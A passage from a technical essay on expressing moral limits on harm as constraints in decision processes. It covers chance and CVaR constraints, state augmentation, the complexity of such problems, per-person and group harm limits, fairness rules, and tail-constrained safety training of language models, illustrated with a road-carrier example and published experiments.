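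A CVaR constraint can enforce a chance constraint, because if the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs averages less than $h$, the probability of reaching $h$ must be below $\delta$. Even a limit on expected harm gives some protection, though it is weak for rare disasters. When harm cannot be negative, $\Pr(H\ge h)\le\mathbb{E}[H]/h$ by Markov's inequality.

### Why occupancy measures are not enough

The carrier can choose between road 1 and the detour by tossing one coin for both days, tossing a separate coin each day, or tossing a coin on the first day and making the opposite choice on the second. All three methods give the same occupancy measure.

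| Policy | Expected harm | Probability of 2 units | Average harm in the worst half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for both days | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| Separate tosses | 1 | ¼ | 1.5 |
| Opposite choices | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three policies also earn 14. The variables in the linear program for expected harm take the same values in every row, so the program cannot express either tail limit.

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, use a medical version of the single toss and the separate tosses to prove that the separate distributions of cost at each stage are not enough to calculate the probability of exceeding a total budget. The difference between the two methods grows with the number of days. Over ten days, the single toss sends every load down road 1 in half of all runs, while separate tosses do so in about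 one run in a thousand.

This is consistent with the theorem of Svegliato and colleagues that every moral principle can be expressed as a constraint on occupancy measures, because they define a policy as depending only on the current state. Their proof recovers the policy by dividing each occupancy by the total for its state, then substitutes the result into the principle. This works only for policies that fit their definition. Of the carrier's three policies, only the separate tosses do. The other two require the carrier to remember what it did on the first morning, and the division turns both into separate tosses.

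The theorem also needs the principle to depend only on states the policy reaches, because at other states the division is zero by zero. The theorem holds under these conditions, but the resulting constraint may be nonlinear, as Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge. If the carrier takes a road with probability $p_1$ on the first morning and, independently, $p_2$ on the second, the probability of two units of harm is $p_1p_2$. A cap of 0.1 on this probability allows the carrier to use a road only on the first morning or only on the second, but rules out the midpoint, where both probabilities are ½ and their product is ¼. The cap is therefore nonlinear, because linear constraints that allow two points also allow their midpoint.

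Under this cap, the carrier can do as well without memory as with it. It can take road 1 on the first morning and again with probability 0.1 on the second, for an expected reward of 14.6. Memory becomes valuable when harm depends on luck. Suppose a load on either road leaks half the time, doing two units of harm when it does and none otherwise, and total harm must never reach four. Without memory, the carrier can use a road on only one morning and earns 14. With memory, it can take road 1 on the first morning and again on the second unless the first load leaked, for an expected reward of $10+\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot4=17$.

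### Adding harm so far to the state

State augmentation solves this by replacing each state $s$ with a pair $(s,k)$, where $k$ is the total harm so far. In the original example without leaks, the carrier's second morning splits into one state with no harm so far and another with one unit. All three coin-tossing policies reach the state with one unit half the time. In that state, the carrier always takes road 1 under the single toss, half the time under separate tosses, and never under opposite choices. The policies' occupancies now differ, and the occupancy of road 1 in that state equals the probability of two units of harm.

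In general, one can charge the agent a single unit at the step where total harm first reaches $h$. The expected charge is then the probability of reaching $h$. If $c(s,a,s')$ is the harm to all parties in one step, the chance constraint becomes

$$\sum_{s,k,a}x(s,k,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[k<h\le k+c(s,a,s')\bigr]\le\delta,$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. This is linear in the new occupancies. A chance constraint is thus an ordinary limit on an expected cost in a larger decision process, and the earlier results about linear programs and multipliers apply to it.

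For CVaR, the charge at each step is the amount by which the step increases the excess over $\nu$:

$$\max(k+c(s,a,s')-\nu,\,0)-\max(k-\nu,\,0).$$

For $\nu\ge 0$, these charges add up to $\max(H-\nu,0)$ over a run. The constraint is therefore linear when $\nu$ is fixed, but not when $\nu$ varies along with the policy. The designer therefore solves one program for each candidate $\nu$ and keeps the best result. If harms are whole numbers, the designer needs to check only whole-number values of $\nu$.

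Suppose the carrier's worst half of runs may average at most 1.5 units.

| $\nu$ | What the limit then requires | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Expected harm at most 0.75 | 12.5 |
| 1 | Probability of 2 units at most ¼ | 15.5 |
| 2 | Impossible, since $\nu$ alone exceeds 1.5 | none |

The best policy takes road 1 on the first morning and again with probability ¼ on the second. Its expected harm is 1.25 units, so it would break a cap of one expected unit. Using a single toss to decide both days satisfies that cap but breaks the limit on severe harm.

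Randomising between acceptable policies can also break a CVaR limit. A policy that does one unit of harm for certain and a policy with a ¼ chance of doing two units both have a worst-half average of 1. If the carrier tosses a coin to choose between them, it does two units with probability ⅛ and one unit with probability ½, so the worst half averages 1.25. The Lagrangian argument relied on mixing policies freely, so it holds for each fixed $\nu$ but not for the CVaR limit as a whole. Chance constraints don't have this problem, because mixing two policies averages their probabilities of reaching $h$.

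CVaR also raises a difficulty for learning programs. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard augmentation, introduced by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, gives the learner no signal until the end of a run. Their version gives a signal at every step, much like the charges above. They also warn about a different method, published by Chow and co-authors in 2015, that breaks CVaR into steps without recording past costs. Later work showed that this method can miss the best policy. Rigter and colleagues built their algorithm on it, so their algorithm is in doubt, although their point about ties still stands.

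If a limit must hold in every run, the designer can track the remaining allowance instead of the harm so far. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds this allowance to the state and makes the task cost infinite once the allowance falls below zero. In practice, the method uses a large finite cost, which only approximates the absolute limit. Because the initial allowance is part of the state, an agent trained with many allowances can learn a single policy for all of them.

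### The cost in states and computation

To enforce a chance constraint when harms are whole numbers, the program must track the total harm so far, with all totals of $h$ or more treated as one value. This multiplies the number of states by at most $h+1$. A CVaR constraint may require distinguishing every possible total. Limits on how harm is shared require a separate total for each party, which multiplies the number of states again.

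Discounted or fractional harm can produce too many distinct totals to list, so the program has to round. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, round the initial harm allowance down and each deduction from it up. Any policy that passes the rounded test also meets the true limit, but a policy whose harm often ends just below the limit may fail the test.

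Lu and Yi also ask how much data an agent needs if it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted loss of reward and $\rho$ the margin by which the policy used for comparison stays below the permitted probability. Write $T=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that matter after discounting. Up to logarithmic factors, and with a fixed bound on how many next states each action can lead to, the number of samples the agent needs for each pair of an original state and an action grows as

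$$\frac{T^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{T}{\rho^2}.$$

They prove that no method can do substantially better. The harm record requires little extra data, because the same estimates of the original transitions apply at every level of remaining allowance. But their algorithm assumes that a separate planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, and solving it may take far too long.

The difficulty is that an $h$ of one million has only seven digits but can multiply the number of states a millionfold. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, show that no method can always avoid such growth unless P = NP. Even checking whether one fixed policy stays within a budget with the required probability is NP-hard, even if no state can recur.

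Choosing the policy is harder still. Haase and Kiefer study a version of this problem that also allows combined conditions, such as a total between two values. They show that if states cannot recur, the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If states can recur, it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P = NP.

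Requiring certainty doesn't make the problem easy either. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that keeping total harm within a budget at all times is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. When harm cannot be negative, this is a chance constraint in which the permitted probability of exceeding the budget is zero. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Suppose the carrier's cargo changes daily, so the extra reward and the harm from using the road also change. Choosing which days to use the road is then the same as choosing items for the bag, with harm in place of weight. Randomising doesn't help here, since some deterministic policy always does at least as well.

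Approximation is often easier. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a method for finding nearly optimal deterministic policies, both for limits on expected cost and for limits that must hold with certainty. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. But *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that finding any acceptable policy is NP-hard when two or more limits must always hold. A designer who counts harm in small whole numbers can avoid these difficulties, because the enlarged linear program stays manageable.

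### Choosing treatments under a chance limit

Early learning methods for tail limits found locally optimal policies, which may not be the best overall. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) studied both chance and CVaR constraints in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, when few others had studied either. Their algorithms add the accumulated cost to the state and adjust the policy, the multiplier and, for CVaR, the value of $\nu$ together. They proved that the algorithms converge to such policies and tested them on deciding when to stop a process and on recommending advertisements.

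In August 2026, Kim and Jang proposed a different method for planners who have records of past decisions but no reliable model of the transitions. They estimate the outcome and the full distribution of total cost for each strategy on a short list, then choose the strategy with the best outcome among those whose probability of exceeding the budget is within a permitted limit. The cost is a quantity such as the number of treatments or crew-hours, which is not always a harm, but the method would work the same way for a lifetime dose limit.

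They compared this rule with one that limits only the expected cost. In a sepsis simulation with a budget of 12 treatments, 12 of the 21 candidate strategies had an expected cost within the budget, but five of those 12 exceeded it in more than a fifth of runs. With a 20% tolerance and some artificial estimation error, strategies chosen by the expected-cost rule exceeded the budget 42.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for those chosen by the chance rule.

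The table gives averages over a range of budgets in four settings where the true results are known. "Outcome lost" is the shortfall, in percentage points, from the best strategy whose true expected cost is within the budget. The last two columns show how often a rule chose a strategy whose true expected cost was over the budget.

| Setting | Outcome lost, expected-cost rule | Outcome lost, chance rule | Over budget on average, expected-cost rule | Over budget on average, chance rule |
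|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.5 | 16.9 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Tumour growth | 0.5 | 11.1 | 15.2% | 0.02% |
| Intensive care, partly synthetic | 3.5 | 14.9 | 7.3% | 0% |
| Engine maintenance | 0.4 | 9.5 | 5.3% | 0.21% |

In the sepsis simulation, the chance rule lowered survival by 26.6 percentage points with a budget of 12. That loss would be hard to justify unless exceeding the budget were itself very dangerous. At a tolerance of 50%, the loss was only 2.5 points.

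In a real trial of an app that helps people drink less, reducing the risk of sending too many notifications lowered engagement only slightly. With a budget of 15 notifications, the estimated probability of exceeding the budget fell from 14.9% to 11.5%, while the expected number of times a user engaged with the app fell from 2.66 to 2.63.

Kim and Jang also bound the error from estimating the cost distributions. With $n$ independent records and $K$ candidate strategies, the true probability of exceeding the budget is at most the tolerance plus

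$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\eta)}{2n}},$$

for all accepted strategies at once, with probability at least $1-\eta$. The drinking trial had 349 participants and 17 candidate strategies, so at 95% confidence a 20% tolerance guarantees only about 30%.

This bound does not cover errors in a model that predicts the costs. In the intensive-care setting, one such model underestimated the costs of some strategies and overestimated the costs of others. The chosen strategies then exceeded the budget up to 32% of the time, although the tolerance was 20%.

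A CVaR limit was much stricter than a chance limit at the same nominal level. In the sepsis simulation, with the tolerance and the worst fraction both set at 20%, the chosen strategies exceeded the budget about 10% of the time under the chance limit and about 2% under the CVaR limit. When Kim and Jang compared the limits at equal probabilities of exceeding the budget, the outcomes in the three medical settings differed by less than one percentage point on average. They recommend a chance limit when any overrun is equally bad and CVaR when larger overruns do more harm. CVaR fits most moral limits on harm because larger overruns usually do more harm.

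### Tail limits in training language models

Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a variant called Safe RLHF, one learned model scores helpfulness and another scores harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the goal of training as maximising the language model's expected helpfulness score while keeping its expected harmfulness score below a threshold. Each run consists of one prompt and one answer. As with other limits on expected harm, many harmless answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

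In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replace the limit on the mean with a comparison of whole distributions. Ideally, the trained model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harmfulness. To measure progress towards this, they rank each model's harm scores, compare scores of equal rank, and add up the gaps wherever the trained model's score is lower. The total must reach a set amount. Weights on the gaps can emphasise the worst scores, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

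Chittepu and colleagues' constraint adds up improvements without subtracting deteriorations. A model could therefore satisfy it even if its worst answers became worse, as long as its mild answers became much milder. They state that the guarantee on CVaR holds only if such deteriorations disappear, and report that the deteriorations usually shrink towards zero during training.

In tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, the harmfulness scorer classified 93% of answers as safe after Safe RLHF and 97% after training with the CVaR weights. Two of the seven weightings did worse than Safe RLHF, at 88% and 92%. The CVaR version improved the worst scores but had a higher average harmfulness score than Safe RLHF, as one might expect, since CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. It also tended to be less helpful.

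The scorer used to evaluate these answers had also guided the training, so a separate test is more informative. On adversarial prompts, another model rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time and more harmful 24.9% of the time, with ties on the rest. Results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so the difference is too small to show which method is less harmful.

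In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) apply a chance constraint to training an existing model for a new task. They measure how much less likely the model has become to give each of a set of safe answers, and they limit the fraction of examples on which this loss exceeds a threshold. The probability is thus over examples, not over repeated answers to one prompt. They prove that a limit on the average loss can leave many examples above the threshold. Markov's inequality would bound how many if losses could not be negative, but the model may improve on some examples during training, and these gains can offset any number of serious losses in the average.

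A yes-or-no count is hard to optimise by small adjustments, so Entesari and Fazlyab substitute a smoother condition that implies the chance constraint. With the settings in their main experiments, a threshold of 0.1 and a permitted fraction of 5%, that condition simplifies to

$$\text{average of }\max(\text{loss},0)\le 0.005.$$

This is the CVaR formula with $\nu=0$. Dividing 0.005 by 0.05 gives 0.1, so the worst 5% of examples can lose at most 0.1 on average. The tested constraint therefore still limits an average, but gains on some examples cannot offset losses on others.

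The experiment used three models, each trained on ordinary tasks with half of the training data replaced by harmful examples. Before this training, a classifier flagged 35% of the answers that the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, gave to harmful prompts. After training on school mathematics, it flagged 64% without the constraint and 36% with it. Accuracy on the mathematics rose from 17% to 63% without the constraint, but only to 27% with it.

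A limit on deterioration still allows whatever harm is present at the starting point. The preliminary safety training had made the other two models worse. It raised the share of answers the classifier flagged from 43% to 55% for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 55% to 79% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The constraint then kept both models close to these higher levels. Choosing a baseline is a moral decision here, as it was for the carrier that had always used road 1.

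CVaR can also serve as the objective rather than a limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of answers. This pushes the model to improve its worst answers but sets no limit on harm.

Checking whether a finished model meets a limit on the probability of harm can take millions of samples. A developer who samples answers independently and finds none harmful needs about three million of them to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is below one in a million. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, reduce the work by using a model's internal features to search first among continuations that are likely to be harmful. This gives a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt, even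 when that probability is extremely small. If the bound exceeds the permitted probability, the model breaks the limit, but a lower bound cannot prove that a model complies.

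## Limiting each party's expected harm

Under a cap on expected total harm, the carrier put all of the harm on village 1. A designer can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each party:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[H_i]\le\tau_i\quad\text{for every party } i.$$

This constraint limits each party's expected harm ex ante, before the outcome is known. The tolerance $\tau_i$ can differ between parties. For example, it might be lower for a village with a school beside the road.

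### One inequality per party

Let $\bar c_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c_i(s,a,s')$ be the average harm that an action does to party $i$ alone. In terms of occupancy measures, the limits are

$$\sum_{s,a}\bar c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le\tau_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n.$$

The linear program now has $n$ inequalities of this form, one for each party, instead of the single inequality for total harm. The states stay the same. They don't have to include a record of past harm, as they would for tail limits, because a party's expected total harm is the sum of its expected harms at each step.

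Suppose each village has a tolerance of 1. If the carrier sends an average of $n_1$ loads down road 1 and $n_2$ down road 2, its expected reward is $8+6n_1+5n_2$, and the limits require $n_1\le1$ and $n_2\le1$. The carrier does best by sending an average of one load down each road, which gives an expected reward of 19 and expected harms of $(1,1)$. The table compares this with limits on the total harm.

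| Limit on expected harm | Best expected reward | Harm to village 1 | Harm to village 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Each village at most 1 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Total at most 1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Each village at most ½ | 13.5 | ½ | ½ |

The first two rows have the same total harm, as do the last two. Preventing the carrier from concentrating the harm reduces the reward by one point in the first pair and by half a point in the second.

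Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of $n$ people a $1/n$ chance of the same harm. The total expected harm is one unit in both cases, but people find it especially troubling to single out a victim. A tolerance of half a unit per person rules out the certain harm and, when $n$ is at least 2, permits the shared risk. In another example, a hospital could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. With a limit on Billy's own expected harm, the number of patients who need organs doesn't affect whether killing him is permitted.

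Separate limits also make it unnecessary to compare one party's harm with another's. If traffic disturbs sleep in one village and damages crops in the other, a cap on total harm requires measuring lost sleep and crop damage in a common unit. With separate limits, each harm can have a tolerance in its own units, although somebody still has to decide that the tolerances are fair.

Separate limits for each party do not limit the total harm. Suppose road 2 passes ten hamlets instead of village 2, and each load does one unit of harm to every hamlet. Without limits, the carrier takes road 1 twice and does two units of harm. With a tolerance of 1 for each settlement, it sends one load down each road and does eleven units of harm. The designer can cap the total by adding one more inequality. With a cap of 2, the carrier sends one load down road 1 and takes road 2 with probability 0.1 on the other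 day, earning 14.5.

The limits also leave open how chance distributes the harm. In the original example, both coin-tossing policies and the policy of sending one load down each road meet the limits and earn 19. With a single toss for both days, one village always suffers two units, twice its tolerance, but the policy still complies because each village's expected harm before the toss is one unit.

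### The Golden Rule, act utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance

Nashed and colleagues built three constraints that depend on how each member of the moral community fares. Each is a simplified version of a well-known ethical idea. Member $i$ has its own set of states, and $V_i(s_i)$ is how well it can expect to do from state $s_i$. For two of the constraints the agent also needs a model of how its actions affect the others. This model has two parts:

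- $p_i(s,s_i)$ is the probability that member $i$ is in state $s_i$ when the agent is in state $s$.
- $f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')$ is the probability that the agent's move from $s$ to $s'$ causes member $i$ to move from $s_i$ to $s_i'$.

The agent can then work out member $i$'s expected value before it acts, $\hat V_i(s)$, and after it takes action $a$, $\check V_i^{a}(s)$:

$$\hat V_i(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s,s_i)\,V_i(s_i),$$

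$$\check V_i^{a}(s)=\sum_{s_i}p_i(s,s_i)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{s_i'}f_i(s,s',s_i,s_i')\,V_i(s_i').$$

The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them. As a constraint, it forbids the agent to leave anyone worse off than before by more than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\hat V_i(s)-\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and member } i.$$

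Act utilitarianism requires the action that produces the most well-being overall. Here the agent must choose an action whose total for the community is within $\tau$ of the best available:

$$\sum_i\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\ge\max_{a}\sum_i\check V_i^{a}(s)-\tau\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The veil of ignorance comes from John Rawls, who proposed that people should choose as if they did not know their own circumstances. The designer lists the features of a state that count as personal circumstances, such as which lane a car is in. The constraint is

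$$|V^{\pi}(s)-V_i(s_i)|\le\tau$$

for every member $i$ and every pair of states $s$ and $s_i$ that agree on all the other features. In other words, the agent may expect to do neither much better nor much worse than others whose situation differs only in ways it is supposed to ignore.

The Golden Rule is the closest of the three to a limit on each party's expected harm, since it applies to each member separately. But it applies at every step, not to the total over a run. Suppose a village's value falls by 1 with each load that passes through it. With a tolerance below 1, the carrier cannot use any road, and it earns 8. With a tolerance of 1 or more, it may use any road every day, so it takes road 1 twice and earns 20. No tolerance leads it to send one load down each road. In a longer problem, a party could lose almost $\tau$ at every step and end up far worse off, even though each step complied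 with the rule.

The veil constraint does not limit harm to others. It treats the values $V_i$ as fixed numbers and includes no model of how the agent affects anyone, so the agent can comply only by changing its own expected outcome. A car that expects to do much better than cars in the other lane could satisfy the constraint by slowing down, even if nobody else benefited.

### Cars merging into one lane

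Nashed and colleagues tested the constraints on a simulated road that narrows from two lanes to one. A car with the right of way can let a car from the other lane merge ahead of it, or it can continue. Each car loses one point for every time step before it reaches the single lane, so the tolerances roughly measure delay in time steps. The moral community is the other cars, and at most two cars queue in each lane. A car without a moral constraint always continues.

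The table shows which tolerances lead to each kind of behaviour. Some states on the "dangerous road" carry an extra risk of an accident. The results for the veil cover only deterministic policies.

| Constraint | No policy complies | Always lets others merge | Depends on the state | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian | never | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | from 3.80 |
| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | from 0.48 |
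| Golden Rule, dangerous road | below 0.50 | never | never | from 0.50 |
| Veil over the lane | below 1.69 | never | never | from 1.69 |
| Veil over whether the car is moving | below 1.50 | never | never | from 1.50 |
| Veil over both | below 1.78 | never | never | from 1.78 |

The dangerous road has at least one state in which every action lowers some other car's expected value by half a point or more. The Golden Rule compares each member's prospects before and after the action, so with a tolerance below 0.50 it forbids every action in that state. The utilitarian constraint instead compares the actions with each other. One of them always has the highest total, so the car always has a permitted action, even when all the actions are bad.

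The two constraints differ in the same way when the carrier's detour closes. With a tolerance below 1, the Golden Rule forbids both roads, so no policy complies. The utilitarian constraint permits both roads even with zero tolerance, because each lowers total harm by one unit. Under this constraint, the carrier takes road 1 twice.

Nashed and colleagues welcome the Golden Rule's failure as a warning, but their results also show how easily a developer could bypass it. On the dangerous road, a developer who raised the tolerance until the software produced a policy would remove all restraint, because the lowest tolerance that allows any policy also allows the car to continue every time, as it would with no moral constraint.

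Even with zero tolerance, the Golden Rule does not make the agent give way every time, whereas the utilitarian constraint does at any tolerance below 1.80. One reason is that the Golden Rule counts only losses from the present position, so a car that was going to wait anyway loses nothing when the agent refuses to let it in. The utilitarian constraint also counts the benefit that car would have gained by merging.

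Both constraints depend heavily on the agent's model of its effects on others. When Nashed and colleagues replaced the probabilities $f_i$ with uniform ones, both constraints let the car continue every time, at any tolerance, because uniform probabilities make every action look equally good for others. A car with a poor model can therefore satisfy the constraints more easily than a car with a good one.

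### A welfare floor for each person

The same kind of limit has recently appeared in work on aligning AI systems with the preferences of people who disagree. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two options. When it allocates kidneys, for example, the options are patients, with features such as years spent waiting and the years of life a transplant would add. The list of weights $\theta_n$ describes how much person $n$ values each feature, and the list $\psi$ describes how strongly the system's choices favour each feature, averaged over the pairs of options it will face. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives $\theta_n^{\top}\psi$, person $n$'s expected welfare relative to random choice.

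The list $\psi$ does the job that the occupancy measure does in a Markov decision process. Everyone's welfare is a weighted sum of its entries, and the lists a system can achieve form a solid with flat faces. What Wojtowicz and colleagues call harm-bounded alignment is therefore a linear program:

$$\max_{\psi}\;\sum_n w_n\,\theta_n^{\top}\psi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_n^{\top}\psi\ge b_n\ \text{ for every person } n.$$

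Here $w_n$ is person $n$'s weight in the average and $b_n$ is a floor on that person's welfare. If harm means welfare lost compared with random choice, the floor limits the person's expected harm to $-b_n$. A floor of zero is always achievable, because choosing at random gives everyone a welfare of zero. This is a modest guarantee, since most people would think they were owed more than a random decision.

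As with the earlier limits, there are multipliers $\eta_n\ge0$ for which the solution also maximises a penalised objective, in this case

$$\sum_n(w_n+\eta_n)\,\theta_n^{\top}\psi.$$

The multiplier is zero for anyone whose welfare is above their floor. Protecting people therefore means giving extra weight to the preferences of only those who would otherwise fall below their floor.

The extra weight a party needs depends on how much the agent could gain by harming it. When each village has a tolerance of half a unit, the carrier's multipliers are 6 for village 1 and 5 for village 2, because all three routes are then worth 4 after the weighted harm is subtracted. Village 1 has the higher multiplier despite the equal limits because the carrier gains more from each unit of harm to it.

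In one test, Wojtowicz and colleagues took the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared answers from language models, and calculated how each annotator would fare under several ways of combining those preferences. Some annotators did worse than under random choice when the system maximised average welfare, when it used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, and when it followed a rule equivalent to letting a randomly drawn annotator decide. Harm-bounded alignment kept every annotator at or above the floor but lowered mean welfare, and the loss grew as the floor rose towards zero.

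A small number of annotators accounted for this loss. Their floors were binding, and removing one of them from the data made everyone else better off. Protecting people from being sacrificed for the total can therefore let one person with unusual preferences limit the welfare of thousands. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the person stands to lose. An unwelcome style of answer is a much smaller harm than losing a kidney transplant, but a floor of zero treats them alike.

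Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a compromise, which they call public spirit. A person accepts a loss relative to some reference system if society gains enough from it:

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{personal loss}\;\le\;\gamma\times\text{gain in average welfare}.$$

With $\gamma=0$, nobody may lose anything. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, nobody may lose more than the average gain, and with $\gamma=1$ only the average matters. For each value of $\gamma$, the limit is still one linear inequality per person. Another limit, in the opposite direction, caps how much the average welfare of everyone except person $n$ may fall below its level under the reference system.

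Setting a floor for each person requires estimating each person's preferences well, which is harder than estimating the average well. Each annotator made about 57 comparisons, and the fitted weights predicted roughly three quarters of the choices held back for testing. When Wojtowicz and colleagues used a more flexible model of preferences, the annotators' estimated welfare correlated at 0.79 with the original estimates. Some people the program places above the floor may therefore be below it.

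The method covers only one-step decisions, in which the system's answer to one question does not affect which question comes next. For an agent that acts over many steps, occupancy measures would replace $\psi$, and each floor would again be one linear inequality.

### Limits for groups

A designer who cannot estimate harm to each person may be able to estimate it for groups. If a group $G$ has fixed members, its expected average harm is

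$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[H_i],$$

which is a weighted sum of occupancies, so a cap on it is linear. Requiring two groups' averages to differ by at most some amount is linear too, and takes two inequalities.

The mathematics is less convenient when the policy affects how many members of a group the agent deals with. A hospital that turns some patients away might want to limit the average harm per patient it treats, which is a ratio of two expectations. A cap of $\tau$ on this ratio is still linear, because the designer can multiply through by the expected number of patients and require

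$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm to patients in } G]\le\tau\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of patients in } G].$$

A limit on the difference between two such ratios is generally not linear.

Requiring equal harm can also lead to different behaviour from capping each party's harm. If the carrier must do equal expected harm to both villages, it sends one load down each road, as it does with a tolerance of 1 for each village. But if road 2 closes, village 2 suffers no harm, so the carrier must take the detour twice to keep the harms equal, and it earns 8. With the two tolerances, it could still send one load down road 1 and earn 14.

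Beckers and colleagues propose a penalty for disproportionate harm to a group. In their example, two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The victims of one policy are in effect a random selection, while the victims of the other all come from one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. The total harm is the same, but most people would judge the policies very differently. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a penalty $\alpha$ to the total harm if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by $\beta$. If the 1,000 victims all belong to a group of 2,000, that group's average is 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the whole population.

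If $\alpha$ is large enough, a policy that treats no listed group disproportionately always ranks above one that does, whatever their sums. If every policy treats some group disproportionately, they all incur the same penalty and only the sum matters. A solution therefore always exists, but the penalty does not grow with the excess or with the number of groups affected. Once a policy treats one group disproportionately, further harm to that group is penalized no more than equal harm to anyone else.

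A penalty based on a comparison with the average can also reward extra harm. Suppose the two villages have equal populations, $\beta$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 3. Taking road 1 on one day and the detour on the other causes harm of $(1,0)$. Village 1's harm is half a unit above the average, which is more than $\beta$, so the policy scores $1+3=4$. Using each road once causes harm of $(1,1)$ and scores 2. By this measure, harming village 2 as well is better, even though village 1 gains nothing. A cap on each village's own harm never has this effect, because harming one village does not help the agent satisfy the other's limit.

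The same problem shows up in experiments with fairness rules. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, translate a range of these rules into a constrained Markov decision process with several stakeholders. Some rules restrict the outcomes people receive, and others restrict what may influence a decision. In one simulation, a government decides whom to give a health care subsidy, and it costs more to subsidise women than men. Without a fairness rule, the agent almost always subsidised men and never subsidised women. Balakrishnan and colleagues then tried five rules that limit the effect of gender on either the decision or the benefit a person receives. Under at least three of them, the agent gave men and women the same chance of a subsidy by denying it to everybody.

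The gap in benefits narrowed most under a rule that limits the effect of gender on each group's average benefit. The agent satisfied this rule by subsidising women more often than men, which reduced its reward by about 20%. This percentage deserves little weight because the published formulas do not fit the results. Under the formulas, a subsidy never adds more to a person's benefit than it costs the government, so an agent without a fairness rule would gain nothing by subsidising anyone.

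Balakrishnan and colleagues also used data from COMPAS, a tool that assesses defendants in the United States before trial. They compared three rules: limiting the total effect of race on the decision to detain, limiting only its direct effect, and removing race from the agent's inputs. All three narrowed the gap in detention rates between two racial groups. Removing race narrowed it most but reduced reward the most.

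The standard theory of constrained processes does not cover some of the SCALES constraints. For example, a rule about the effect of gender may compare how the current policy treats a person with how it would have treated someone of another gender, so the cost function changes whenever the policy does. The algorithm that Balakrishnan and colleagues used assumes fixed costs. It performed well in their simulations, but they suggest developing one specifically for changing costs.

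Even a well-chosen group limit can allow severe harm to one member. Suppose village 1 has 100 households and its limit allows an average of one unit of harm per household. The carrier complies if every household suffers one unit, but also if one household on a sharp bend suffers 100 units and the others suffer none. Splitting the village into smaller groups helps only if the division happens to separate that household from enough of its neighbours.

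Limits for individuals don't have this gap. They also protect groups, because a group's average harm can never exceed the harm to its worst-off member. Beckers and colleagues allow a group to consist of one person and suggest that the list of groups might include every set of up to five people. Such a list therefore gives the same protection as listing each person separately.

Gas safety in Great Britain is a real example of a misleading average. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the average risk of dying from gas use was 1 in 1,510,000 a year across the whole population in the late 1990s. The risk was greater for tenants, many of them young, whose landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks. The regulator responded with enforcement and publicity, even though the average risk was very low.

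### Individual and societal risk in British regulation

HSE regulates the risks that work poses to workers and the public. In its 2001 document, it contrasts an "equity-based" criterion, which gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, with a "utility-based" one, which weighs the benefits of a safety measure against its cost. HSE objects that the utility-based criterion sets no upper bound on risk, while the equity-based one can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much. HSE combines the two criteria in its own framework and also takes account of the best available technology.

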